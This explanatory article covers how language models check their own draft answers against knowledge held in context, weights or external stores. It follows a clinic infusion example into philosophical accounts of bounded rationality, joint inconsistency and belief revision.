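# How language models check their own answers against background knowledge when context is limited

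## What does a language model check when it reviews its own answer?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. After a model answers a question, a user or developer can ask it to look for mistakes in its answer. Researchers call this self-critique, and the model usually revises the answer afterward.

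Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used two common forms of self-correction in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. In the shorter form, the model answers a question, then receives the question again with its own answer and a request to revise it. In the longer form, the model also writes a critique of its answer before revising it. In both forms, the same unchanged model runs again on a longer text, so what it can find depends on what it has to compare the answer with.

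### The window, the weights and the outside store

Background knowledge is any information relevant to an answer. It can be in the model's context, in what the model learned during training, or in an external source.

Models process text as tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break up into several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters for Gemini models, so 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words.

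The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the Claude models, this includes the response the model is still generating. The application sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn, so when a model critiques and revises its answer, the question, draft, critique and revision all count towards the limit. Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer, and that counts too. In the standard arrangement that Anthropic describes, the software drops this reasoning once the user sends the next message. A model that reviews its answer at that point has the answer in its window but not the reasoning that led to it.

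A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold whatever the model can recall without looking anything up. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, calls this parametric memory and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text. This memory has a cutoff date, which OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists as April 30, 2026 for that company's most capable model. The weights lack later events and most of what never appeared in the training text, such as a small clinic's staff rota.

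The outside store is everything else that a system can reach, such as files, databases, web pages and notes from earlier conversations. This material can affect an answer only after it enters the window. Retrieval means searching the store and copying selected passages into the window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes Projects, a feature for working with a collection of documents, which loads only the content that seems relevant to the question. Sometimes the model itself starts the search. Anthropic notes that Claude is more likely to search, read and check before answering when the user chooses a higher effort setting.

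Text also moves out of the context window. When a conversation nears the limit, the application can ask the model to summarize it, then replace the conversation with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary may drop details. The Claude chat application keeps the full history outside the window, so the model has to look up any dropped detail there. Other chat interfaces discard the oldest messages first.

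Anyone can read the text in a model's context window or in a file, but the weights contain no list of sentences, so we usually have to ask the model to learn what information they hold. As a working definition, a model's belief is a claim that it asserts consistently when asked in different ways. This definition leaves open whether models have minds and whether norms of rationality apply to them. Psychologists use the term "metacognition" for monitoring and controlling one's own mental activity. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) similarly write in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* that, when applied to AI systems, the term should refer to a functional capacity and should not imply conscious introspection.

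### How large the window is

The leading models of 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. The table lists the figures from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra and Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

| Model | Stated size, in tokens | Longest output, in tokens | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1 million | 128,000 | Anthropic |
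| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 for input | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,048,576 for input | 65,536 | Google |

Google states the same input limit for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic and OpenAI count the output as part of the window, while Google's model pages list separate input and output limits, so the figures do not all measure the same thing. For one specialised model, Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give a single limit for input and output. Google estimates that a million tokens is roughly 600,000 to 800,000 English words, and Anthropic puts it at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

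The size of the context window also depends on the product. Anthropic lists a million-token window for Claude Haiku 5.5 in its chat application and a 500,000-token window in its Cowork product. Claude Sonnet 5 has a million-token window in Cowork, but the software compacts the conversation at 500,000 tokens.

The product usually fills part of the context window with its own instructions and saved notes before the user's first message. Long inputs can also cost more, so a developer may have reason to leave out a document even when it would fit. For example, OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra and raises the output price by half on any request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

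A model's stated context size is the maximum amount of text it accepts, which may be more than it can use well. Anthropic cautions that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

### An example: the Friday infusion

Suppose that a patient asks a clinic's assistant, which runs on a language model, when her next infusion is. Three statements matter:

- (a) The clinic gives infusions only when Dr Rao is on site.
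- (b) Dr Rao is never on site on Fridays.
- (c) The next infusion is on Friday.

Statements (a) and (b) are background knowledge, and (c) is the model's draft answer.

A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together. Any two of these three statements are consistent. If the clinic gives infusions only from Monday to Thursday, (a) and (b) are both true. If Dr Rao works on Fridays, (a) and (c) are both true. If another doctor may supervise infusions, the clinic can give one on Friday when Dr Rao is away, so (b) and (c) can both be true.

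These three statements cannot all be true: (a) the clinic gives infusions only on days when Dr Rao is on site, (b) Dr Rao is not on site on Friday, and (c) the clinic gives an infusion on Friday. Together, (a) and (c) imply that Dr Rao is on site on Friday, which contradicts (b). Logicians can describe this as a joint inconsistency, meaning a conflict among three or more statements when every smaller selection of them is consistent. If (c) is a model's draft answer and the model compares it with (a) and (b) separately, it will correctly report no conflict both times.

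### Four steps of a check

To correct a mistake in a draft answer, the model or the system around it has to choose what to compare the draft with, detect a conflict, find the faulty statement and fix it.

Selection comes first because the conflict appears only when (a), (b) and (c) are considered together. Suppose (a) is in a leaflet that the clinic has put into the context window, and (b) is in a staff rota that stays in a file. The window then holds (a) and (c), which are consistent, so the model can reason faultlessly about both and still approve the Friday appointment. Much of this selection happens before the model starts its review, when the application assembles the window or a search tool picks passages. Even when everything fits, the model still has to do some selection, since it must consider a rule on page 3 together with a rota on page 400.

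The model can detect the conflict only by inference, because the sentence "there are no infusions on Fridays" does not appear in the clinic's documents. It has to derive that from (a) and (b), or derive from (a) and (c) that Dr Rao will be there on Friday and notice that (b) rules this out.

The contradiction shows that at least one of the three statements is false, but not which one. The draft seems most likely to be wrong, since the model has only just produced it, while the leaflet and the rota presumably come from people who work at the clinic. But the rota may be last year's, and Dr Rao may have started working on Fridays since. Or the leaflet may leave out that a colleague covers for her. To identify the error, the model needs more information, such as the date on the rota or a reason to trust one document over another.

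If the rota is out of date, the draft answer can stand and the rota needs correcting. If the draft is wrong, the model should withdraw it, but the patient still needs an answer. Statements (a) and (b) rule out Friday but don't establish which other day is correct. If the model substitutes a plausible weekday, it removes the contradiction but may introduce a new mistake.

Ji and colleagues divide the work differently, into monitoring, evaluation, control and adaptation. Monitoring tracks conditions of the system's own activity, such as its uncertainty. Evaluation interprets those conditions, for instance by treating a disagreement as a reason to look again. Control then changes the immediate output, for example by revising, searching, calling a tool or declining to answer. Adaptation carries the result forward. In the clinic, that could be a corrected note in the assistant's memory, so that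 the next patient does not get the same wrong answer. On their account, monitoring counts as metacognition only if the system can use what it has tracked. A model that remarks on the conflict and then repeats "Friday" would not meet that condition. The four-step division is more useful for tracing a particular error, because the same wrong answer can come from failing to retrieve the rota, failing to draw an inference or revising the answer incorrectly.

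### Consistency is not correctness

Suppose the model finds the conflict, drops Friday and tells the patient that her next infusion is on Wednesday. Dr Rao is on site on Wednesdays, so the new answer is consistent with (a) and (b). But the answer is false, because the appointment book, which the model hasn't seen, lists the infusion for Tuesday. The model can't find this error by rereading the leaflet and the rota, however carefully, because the answer doesn't conflict with them.

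In some tasks, an answer that is consistent with the question is correct by definition. One is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, in which the solver sets true-or-false variables so that a given formula comes out true. Stav and colleagues gave five models SAT problems along with other tests and counted how often a revision turned a right answer into a wrong one. On SAT this happened in at most 2.1% of cases for any model, but the figure went as high as 13.25% on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE, an exam of expert knowledge. They suggest that the difference may arise because SAT answers are easy to check, but note that SAT is a single benchmark. The clinic question is more like the exam in that the fact that decides it is missing from the question.

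### Intrinsic self-correction and external feedback

The model could have avoided the Wednesday mistake by checking the appointment book. The book would have provided external feedback, which is information used in the critique that the model did not produce itself. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a paper on self-improvement in small language models, counts outside knowledge sources, tools and evaluation metrics as external feedback. Stav and colleagues also include feedback from people and from other models. In intrinsic self-correction, the model critiques and revises its answer without any external feedback.

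Rereading a rota that was already in the window when the model wrote its draft is intrinsic self-correction, but if the system fetches the same rota afterwards to check the draft, it is external feedback because it is new to the model. A bare hint can also count as external feedback. Some experimenters guided the revision with the known correct answers, which they call oracle labels. Even if the model is told only "that was wrong", it has information it could not have got from its own draft.

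Stav and colleagues distinguish intrinsic self-correction from correction with external feedback because improvement with feedback does not necessarily show that a model can recognise and correct its own mistakes. At the clinic, intrinsic self-correction could show that the Friday answer was wrong if the leaflet and the rota were both in the context window. It could establish that the infusion is on Tuesday only if the appointment was in the window too.

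## How much consistency can be asked of an agent that cannot check everything?

A person can check the three statements about the Friday infusion in a few seconds. But a clinic's files may contain thousands of statements, and people have more beliefs than they could ever list. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent with that many beliefs must have no inconsistencies among them, or must only find and remove some of the inconsistencies. Much of the disagreement depends on how much work a complete check would take.

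### The cost of a complete check

Comparing statements two at a time takes fairly little work. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n statements, so 140 statements make 9,730 pairs, and someone who took a second per pair would finish in under three hours. But the clinic's three statements would pass this check, since any two of them are consistent with each other.

To be sure of finding every conflict, the agent has to work out whether all its beliefs can be true at once. One way is to draw up a truth table. Suppose the beliefs concern 140 simple claims, such as "Dr Rao is on site on Friday", each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. The table has a row for every combination of true and false, and the beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. With 140 claims there are 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42. Adding one more claim would double the number of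 rows, though it would add only 140 pairs of claims to compare.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* takes this example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak and estimates that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years for the task. To finish even in that time, it would have to check about 2 × 10^24 rows of the truth table a second. The article mistakenly calls the table's 1.4 × 10^42 rows "pairs" of beliefs.

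Instead of filling in the table row by row, a computer can assume that one claim is true, work out what follows, and go back when it reaches a contradiction, which often rules out a huge block of rows at once. But sometimes the contradiction appears only after many more assumptions, and the program has to undo them and try again, perhaps for most of the combinations. The general problem of deciding whether a set of statements can all be true together is called satisfiability, or SAT. No known method is fast for every set of statements, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

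Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, describes computer scientists' rule of thumb that a problem is not hard in principle if the time and memory it needs grow as a polynomial in the size of the input, for example as its square. The number of pairs in a set grows this way, but the number of rows in a truth table grows exponentially, so a bigger computer hardly helps. Millgram adds that the rule is about the general case, which includes the worst inputs. Many real problems have structure that makes them much easier.

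### The chance that a window holds the conflict

An agent with limited memory can consider only some of its statements at a time, so it may never have all the parts of a conflict in view together. Suppose there are n statements in store and the agent looks at a window of k of them, which it picks at random. A particular conflict consists of m statements. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, which is the number of possible windows. If a window holds the whole conflict, its other k − m statements come from the remaining n − m, so there are C(n − m, k − m) windows of this kind. The chance of getting one is therefore

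C(n − m, k − m) / C(n, k)

which is close to (k/n)^m when k is much larger than m. Each further statement in the conflict multiplies the chance by roughly k/n.

The table gives the results for a store of 10,000 statements and a window of 500.

| Statements in the conflict | Chance that a random window holds them all | Minimum number of windows to cover every such group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 |
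| 2 | 0.25% | 401 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 8,046 |

The last column comes from counting alone. The store contains 49,995,000 pairs and a window contains 124,750, so even if no pair appeared in more than one window, the agent would need at least 401 windows to see every pair together. The true minimum may be higher, because some repeats may be unavoidable. If the windows were chosen at random, the agent would need about 24,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one particular triple together.

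The odds are somewhat better when a model reviews its own draft, because the draft is always in the window. In the clinic example, the Friday answer is already there, so only the leaflet and the rota still have to be included, which raises the chance from 0.012% to 0.25%.

In practice, an agent looks for relevant statements rather than picking them at random. Someone who wants to check the Friday appointment will look up Fridays, infusions and Dr Rao, and may find both the leaflet and the rota straight away. Searching this way makes checking feasible. But the agent has to choose what to look at before it knows which statements conflict, so whether it finds a conflict depends heavily on how well it chooses.

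### Enough rationality to count as an agent

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, calls our situation the finitary predicament. We have far too few cognitive resources to pursue every possible inquiry, so we have to decide which ones are worth the effort, usually without knowing what we will find.

His account of rationality begins with how we predict other people's actions. We attribute beliefs and desires to them and expect them to act accordingly. If someone's supposed beliefs had no influence on their actions and they never tried to remove a contradiction, we would say they had no beliefs. Much of philosophy uses an ideal standard, on which a rational agent makes every useful inference and has no inconsistent beliefs. Meeting that standard would require unlimited memory and time, so by that standard no human being would have beliefs either.

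Cherniak proposes minimal rationality instead. Under his minimal inference condition, an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences from its beliefs that would help it choose what to do. Under his minimal consistency condition, it must eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies among its beliefs.

These conditions don't specify which inferences a person will miss. For that, Cherniak turns to a model of memory that psychologists had used for decades. Short-term memory holds what a person is thinking about now. Psychologists at the time put its capacity at about six meaningful units, such as random words, and thought that it lost an item within half a minute unless the person rehearsed it. Long-term memory holds everything else and has no practical limit. When people recall a belief, they copy it into short-term memory, and only there can they reason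 from it, compare it with other beliefs or act on it. (A context window invites comparison with short-term memory, although a language model also draws on its weights.)

Suppose Jones proves that a = b at one stage of a long derivation and that b = c at another. Later he wonders whether a = c and can't work it out. He still believes both equations, and would say so if asked, but he isn't thinking of them together. If he were, and still couldn't see that a = c, we would doubt that he had understood them.

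So we expect more rationality from the beliefs someone is using than from those in storage. Cherniak argues that this would be true of any creature with such a memory. Stored beliefs don't interact, so contradictions among them accumulate unnoticed. The creature can remove these contradictions only when it recalls the beliefs involved. If it were no more rational about recalled beliefs than about stored ones, its beliefs would eventually become too disordered to count as beliefs.

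### Why memory needs files

Since only recalled beliefs can influence a decision, the agent has to recall the right ones at least some of the time. Cherniak argues that if recall were random, the agent's actions would be chaotic even if it reasoned perfectly about whatever came to mind, because those beliefs would usually have nothing to do with its current problem. Searching all of memory would avoid this, but human memory is too large, and the chance to act might pass before the search ended.

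The agent's remaining option is to search only part of its memory, which works better than chance only if related beliefs are stored together. Cherniak compares this to a filing system with files and subfiles. The arrangement depends partly on what the agent tends to need. If two beliefs together imply something useful, that is a reason to file them together. A contradiction between them is also a reason, whatever the agent's interests are.

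Filing beliefs by subject makes some oversights likely. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that bacteria aren't growing in those spots. But they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under practical laboratory lore, as information about contamination, and the second under microbiological theory.

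His other example is about Smith, who knows that a flame can ignite gasoline and that the match in his hand has a flame. He wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty, so he holds the match near the opening to see inside. He has been thinking of the match as a source of light and has stored the fact about gasoline with what he knows about igniting things, so he doesn't connect the two.

Cherniak argues that Smith still believes the match could ignite something, even while failing to recall it. If failing to act on a belief meant not having it, a person who forgets a fact on Monday, uses it on Tuesday and forgets it again on Wednesday would have changed their mind each time. It makes more sense to say that they had the belief throughout but didn't always recall it.

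Smith's mistake is irrational by itself, but the filing system that led to it may be worth having. Cherniak sums this up as "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." But if the files are too large, searching one takes nearly as long as searching everything. If they are too small, the agent will often open the wrong one, and its beliefs may break up into unrelated fragments. Even files of a sensible size don't help if they contain the wrong beliefs. Cherniak claims only that an agent with our limits needs some such system, not that people file their beliefs in the best way.

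This account doesn't explain how an agent can tell that a stored belief is relevant without recalling it first, which is a problem for any search. Cherniak notes that David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, admired how readily the imagination supplies the ideas we need, but could only attribute this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Files partly explain this ability, because Smith can open a file without knowing everything in it. But he still has to choose which file to open, and he chose based on his goal, which was to get light. The belief about the danger was in another file, and his goal gave him no reason to open it.

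### Believing that one of your beliefs is false

Authors sometimes write in a preface that their book must contain some mistakes. But they also believe each statement in the book, or they would have taken it out. If all those statements are true, the preface is false. So the author's beliefs can't all be true together, even though each seems reasonable. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

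The preface paradox is an extreme case of joint inconsistency. Suppose a book contains 1,000 independent statements, and its preface adds that at least one of them is false. If we remove any one statement, the rest can all be true, because the missing statement could be the false one. A context window that held the preface and only 999 of the statements would therefore contain no contradiction.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer concluded that we shouldn't accept that some of our beliefs are false, since doing so guarantees inconsistency. Cherniak thinks this is bad advice, and that whether such an admission is irrational depends on how many beliefs it covers. Someone who asserts a claim and adds that it is false is plainly being irrational, and so is someone who asserts two claims and adds that one of them is false. But a person's total set of beliefs is too large to list, let alone check, and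 is spread across many files, so it is very probably inconsistent already. Admitting that it contains an error therefore does little harm, and the admission is likely to be true.

Size also matters for the simpler reason that, as Harman (1984) points out in *Logic and Reasoning*, a conjunction is often less probable than the statements that make it up. If each of the book's 1,000 statements has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. This gives the author a good reason to write the preface even if the book contains no contradiction. Cherniak's argument about memory is more useful for the other half of the paradox, because it explains why the author needn't be alarmed by the resulting inconsistency.

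### Which consequences are worth drawing?

The philosopher Harman reaches a similar view of inconsistency by separating logic, which is about what follows from what, from reasoning, which is about changing one's beliefs. Reasoning can mean giving up beliefs as well as adding them. For example, q always follows from "p" and "if p then q", but someone who believes both premises shouldn't always come to believe q. If q is absurd, they may do better to give up one of the premises.

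An agent need not believe a consequence of its beliefs that is sensible but useless. A set of beliefs is called closed if it includes every logical consequence of its members. Each belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them pointless, and Harman argues that it would be irrational to fill one's memory with them. His argument applies only to explicit beliefs. People also implicitly believe whatever their explicit beliefs obviously imply, such as that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and these implicit beliefs take up no room in memory.

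Harman also denies that people must always avoid inconsistency. Someone may discover that their beliefs conflict but see no easy fix and have no time to find the best one. He thinks they should sometimes live with the contradiction and try to isolate it, as most people should with a logical paradox they can't solve. He also thinks people should change their views no more than they have reason to, and removing every inconsistency could mean giving up too much. Logicians have turned this idea of limited change into formal rules for revising beliefs.

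Contradictions can still do harm. Harman accepts that, other things being equal, we shouldn't keep believing things that we know can't all be true. If the clinic's staff can't tell whether the rota is out of date, they may keep both documents on file for now, but they shouldn't tell a patient to come on Friday based on either one.

In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Harman wrote that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". The philosopher Jane Friedman later developed this into the precise principle that a person must not have beliefs about a subject if those beliefs would serve none of that person's interests. She calls such a subject junk for that person. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) argue in *In Defense of Clutter* that this principle is too strong.

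Friedman's principle forbids forming beliefs about junk questions, meaning those we have no interest in. One objection uses the example of someone who has good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains, her neighbour will take an umbrella to work. She has no interest in the neighbour's umbrella, but the question crosses her mind and she sees the answer immediately. Under the principle she must not believe it, which seems absurd. One could reply that she has an interest in any question she considers. But then no question would be junk once someone thought of it, and the principle would no longer ban anything for practical reasons.

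Friedman has a stronger example of her own, in which a person has an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. If he also starts forming beliefs about people coming out of the nearby station, he may lose count. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that he shouldn't get distracted, but they think he makes the mistake before he forms a belief. By the time he concludes that more people are leaving than entering, he has already asked himself the question and looked over at the station. Forming the belief then takes hardly any effort.

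Balcerak Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that if there is a rule against clutter, it applies to asking questions. People ought not to ask or consider questions whose answers would serve none of their interests, but once a question has come up, they may answer it as the evidence suggests. The rule is meant as a recommendation rather than a strict ban. It still gives no support to closure, the requirement to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs, because nobody should ask what all those consequences are. It also fits what we know about how clutter does harm better than Harman's version does, since they note that memory storage may not be scarce and that a more serious worry is the speed and accuracy of thinking.

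### When is a task too hard to require?

Harman's 1986 book relies on another kind of argument from limited resources. If one method of revising beliefs is too hard, he reasons, the rational method must be the easier alternative. Millgram examines two of these arguments and thinks both fail.

Harman's first argument is against giving every belief a probability and updating all the probabilities when new evidence arrives. It relies on an equation that seems to require 2^n additions for n beliefs. But Millgram points out that most beliefs don't bear directly on each other. What he believes about his corner grocery affects his views on East Asian politics only through the newspaper he buys there, so if he is sure the newspaper is genuine, he can ignore the grocery. A Bayesian network records these direct dependencies in a diagram, and in a network with the right shape, a program can update the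 probabilities quickly.

Harman's second argument is that people can't keep track of their reasons for every belief, so they shouldn't be required to, and should instead judge a change by whether it makes their beliefs more coherent overall. Millgram replies that a computer can easily store the reasons for its conclusions and delete a conclusion when no reasons for it remain. Measuring the coherence of a whole set of beliefs is probably much harder. Millgram can't prove this because Harman never defined coherence exactly, but he argues that any plausible measure would have to account for support along every path between beliefs, which is hard in principle.

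He also objects to the form of the argument. Suppose John fails his mathematics exam because he can't think clearly when hungry or flustered. A sufficiently detailed model of John would show that he couldn't have solved the problems in that state. If rationality only requires him to do what isn't too hard for him, his wrong answers were rational. The same reasoning would excuse any mistake by anyone, since there is always some explanation of why they made it.

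Perhaps we should ask only for as much consistency as human beings in general can achieve, since many people accept that if someone ought to do something, they must be able to do it. Millgram doubts that this settles the matter. If John knows that he can't think clearly, trying may be pointless, but it doesn't follow that his muddled thinking is rational. Millgram suggests that what counts as too hard depends on our purposes. A teacher may excuse a high school student for failing a problem but not excuse the same student in college three months later, although the student's abilities haven't changed.

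This is a serious difficulty for anyone who starts with a perfect standard and relaxes it whenever someone fails to meet it. Cherniak is less exposed to it because he also sets a minimum. An agent must draw some useful inferences and remove some contradictions to have beliefs at all. But this minimum is vague and low. Smith meets it even as he lights the match, so it can't be the standard we use to criticise him.

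Some philosophers keep perfect consistency as an ideal, even though no human can check every belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their approach to physics, where a model without friction can still show how force and mass are related. We can still use the ideal to rank agents who fall short of it. A reflective adult, for example, checks more beliefs than a young child does and so comes closer to the ideal.

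The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains a weakness in the comparison with physics. Physicists later improve their model by adding friction, while many philosophers treat the ideal agent as their final result. It isn't clear what such an agent would be like, or whether it would reason at all if it already had every answer.

Ranking agents also requires a measure, and a simple count of contradictions doesn't work because an agent with no beliefs would rank first. The ideal also doesn't help an agent decide what to check first. A nurse with ten minutes should compare a patient's prescriptions with each other before she checks the staff parking list, even if the parking list contains more errors. The ideal gives her a reason to fix both, but her choice depends on what is at stake, so she still needs the kind of practical judgement that Cherniak and Harman were trying to describe.

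### Beliefs linked by questions

Dividing beliefs into files explains why people miss conflicts, but it can separate beliefs too much. Fragmentation, a stricter relative of Cherniak's view, holds that a person's beliefs form several separate systems, each of them consistent. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, objects that such a person could believe something in one system and its direct opposite in another. We could then infer nothing about what people don't believe from what they do believe. We could add a rule that any two systems must agree, but we would have no obvious reason to stop at two and no explanation of how isolated systems stay in agreement.

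Hoek starts from the idea that every belief answers a question. He defines a question as a division of all the ways the world could be into groups, one for each complete answer. "What date is it?" divides them more finely than "What month is it?", so anyone who answers the first has also answered the second. In his terms, the question about the month is part of the question about the date.

His main rule is that a minimally rational agent's view on a question must match its views on all the parts of that question. Someone who believes that it is 13 March must believe that it is March. But they needn't believe everything that follows from the date. Similarly, Joe may believe that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs without believing that it holds 156 eggs, because he hasn't done the multiplication.

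This rule links beliefs on different subjects. If I have a view on how old Alice and Bob are, and another on how old Bob and Carmen are, the two must agree on Bob's age. Hoek calls a conflict between beliefs blatant if it concerns a question they share, and opaque otherwise. On his account, a minimally rational agent avoids blatant conflicts but may have opaque ones.

He gives the example of someone who believes three things:

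- He has Wednesday free.
- He has to go to Sarah's birthday party.
- Sarah's birthday party is on Wednesday.

These beliefs answer three questions that don't overlap, so the conflict is hidden from him. But suppose he combines the first belief with the third, and the second with the third. Both combinations now answer whether he has to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday, one with no and the other with yes, so he can't miss the conflict.

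The same approach works for the clinic, where a reviewer could ask, "Will Dr Rao be on site for the next infusion?" The leaflet implies that she will, but the rota and the Friday appointment together imply that she won't.

Hoek adds to the idea of files with another example, in which someone believes that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. These beliefs can't all be true, but they can't sensibly be separated into different files, because any two of them have a person in common. Hoek compares them to a Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object in which every corner looks normal.

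So an agent can have all the relevant beliefs close together and still miss the conflict because it never asks about the three heights at once. Cherniak would say that the agent didn't have all three beliefs in mind together, and that may often be true. But on Hoek's account, the agent can address the problem by asking a question that combines the smaller ones. His account is less useful for explaining why people fail to ask. The microbiologists could have asked whether moulds stop bacteria from growing, and Smith could have asked whether his match was dangerous. Cherniak's files offer a reason why neither question came up, so the two accounts work better together.

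Hoek names three obstacles to asking the right question. The agent may lack the concepts. King William of England thought about war with France, for example, but could not have had a view on nuclear war. The agent may have the concepts but not realise which question would help. Or the question may be too big. If Hob's and Nob's heights could each take 50 values, the question of how tall they are has 2,500 complete answers, and adding Cob raises that to 125,000. Combining 140 independent yes-or-no questions gives 2^140 complete answers, one for each row of the truth table. An agent can combine only a few questions at a time, and it has to choose them before it knows where the conflict is.

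## How can an agent revise its beliefs while looking at only part of them?

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The theory is known as AGM, after their initials, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes it as the dominant one in the field. Its ideal agent forgets nothing and sees every consequence of what it believes. Later theories give the agent a finite memory and let it revise some of its beliefs without looking at the rest.

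### Revision by an ideal agent

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a closed set of sentences K, which means that K contains all its own logical consequences. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. K is therefore infinite even if the agent started with a single sentence.

The agent can change K in three ways:

- Expansion, K + A, adds a sentence A and everything that then follows, even if the result is inconsistent.
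- Contraction, K ÷ A, removes A and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * A, adds A and removes enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent.

One way to revise by A is to contract by its negation and then expand by A.

There are usually several ways to stop K from implying a sentence while keeping as much of K as possible. As Alechina, Jago and Logan explain in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, AGM therefore lists postulates that any rational contraction or revision must meet, rather than defining a single correct operation. The table gives the six basic postulates for revision as Delgrande and Peppas (2018) state them in *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision*.

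| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * A = Cn(K * A) | The new set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | A ∈ K * A | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * A ⊆ K + A | Revision adds nothing that expansion wouldn't add. |
| Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K + A ⊆ K * A | If A doesn't conflict with K, the agent gives nothing up. |
| Consistency | K * A is inconsistent only if A is | The agent ends up consistent unless A contradicts itself. |
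| Extensionality | If A ≡ B, then K * A = K * B | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |

Two further postulates cover revision by a pair of sentences, A and B. Together they require that if B doesn't conflict with K * A, revising by both at once gives the same result as revising by A and then simply adding B.

The postulates for contraction require that the agent gain no beliefs, lose none if it didn't already believe A, and stop believing A unless A is a logical truth. A more controversial postulate, recovery, requires that an agent that gives up A and later accepts it again get back everything it lost (K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A).

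Suppose a clinic's assistant believes that a patient has an infusion on Friday, and therefore that she has one this week. It then finds reason to doubt that she has one this week, so it gives up both beliefs. When a nurse confirms that there is an infusion this week, the recovery postulate requires the assistant to believe again that it is on Friday, although the nurse didn't mention a day. To satisfy the postulate, the assistant had to keep believing that if she has an infusion this week, it is on Friday.

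Delgrande and Peppas also describe a result that Katsuno and Mendelzon proved in 1991. A revision operation satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it corresponds to a ranking of all the ways the world could be, from most to least plausible, with those that fit the agent's current beliefs at the top. After learning A, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible cases where A holds.

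In the example of the Friday infusion, the assistant believes (a), the leaflet's rule that the clinic gives infusions only when Dr Rao is on site, and (b), the rota's statement that she is never there on Fridays. Suppose we treat its draft answer (c), that the next infusion is on Friday, as new information. If the assistant finds it more plausible that Dr Rao will come in on Friday than that the clinic will give the infusion without her, it gives up (b). If it finds the second more plausible, it gives up (a). If it finds them equally plausible, it gives up both beliefs.

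Under the success postulate, the agent always accepts the draft. AGM revision therefore works well for information the agent already trusts but poorly for a draft it wants to check. The ranking is also far too big for a finite agent, since it has to cover every row of a truth table.

### Finite belief bases

A finite agent can instead keep a belief base, a finite list of stored statements whose consequences the agent works out only when it needs them.

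A belief base also preserves information that an AGM belief set loses. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. An agent with contradictory beliefs about Dr Rao therefore has the same belief set as an agent with contradictory beliefs about the car park, because both sets contain every sentence. Their belief bases still differ, so each agent can find out what it needs to repair. Parsia (2009) reports in *Topic-Sensitive Belief Revision* that Hansson and Wassermann (2002), in *Local change*, preferred belief bases partly for this reason and partly because they are easier to compute with.

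The drawback is that the result depends on how the agent divides its information into statements. If it stores "the clinic gives infusions only when Dr Rao is on site, and the car park is free" as one sentence, it can't give up the rule about Dr Rao without also forgetting that the car park is free. If it stored them as two sentences, it could keep the second, even though both versions imply the same things.

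### Three ways to repair the Friday answer

A kernel is a set of stored statements that implies a given sentence but would no longer imply it if any statement were removed. A kernel that implies a contradiction is a minimal inconsistent set. If f stands for "the clinic gives an infusion on Friday" and r for "Dr Rao is on site on Friday", the three statements can be written as f → r, ¬r and f, and they form a minimal inconsistent set.

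Wassermann (2000), in *Local Diagnosis*, explains a method of Hansson's for restoring consistency, which he called semi-revision. The agent adds the new statement to its base, finds every contradictory kernel and removes at least one statement from each. For a base B and a new statement A, the result is

B ? A = (B ∪ {A}) \ σ(the contradictory kernels of B ∪ {A})

where σ, the incision function, picks the statements to remove. It may pick the new one, so an agent that uses semi-revision can reject its own draft.

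For the clinic, there are three repairs that remove only one statement.

| Statement removed | What the other two imply | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The leaflet's rule | The clinic will give an infusion without Dr Rao | A note that a colleague covers for her |
| (b) The rota | Dr Rao will be on site on Friday | A newer rota |
| (c) The draft answer | The clinic gives no infusion on Friday | An appointment book that lists another day |

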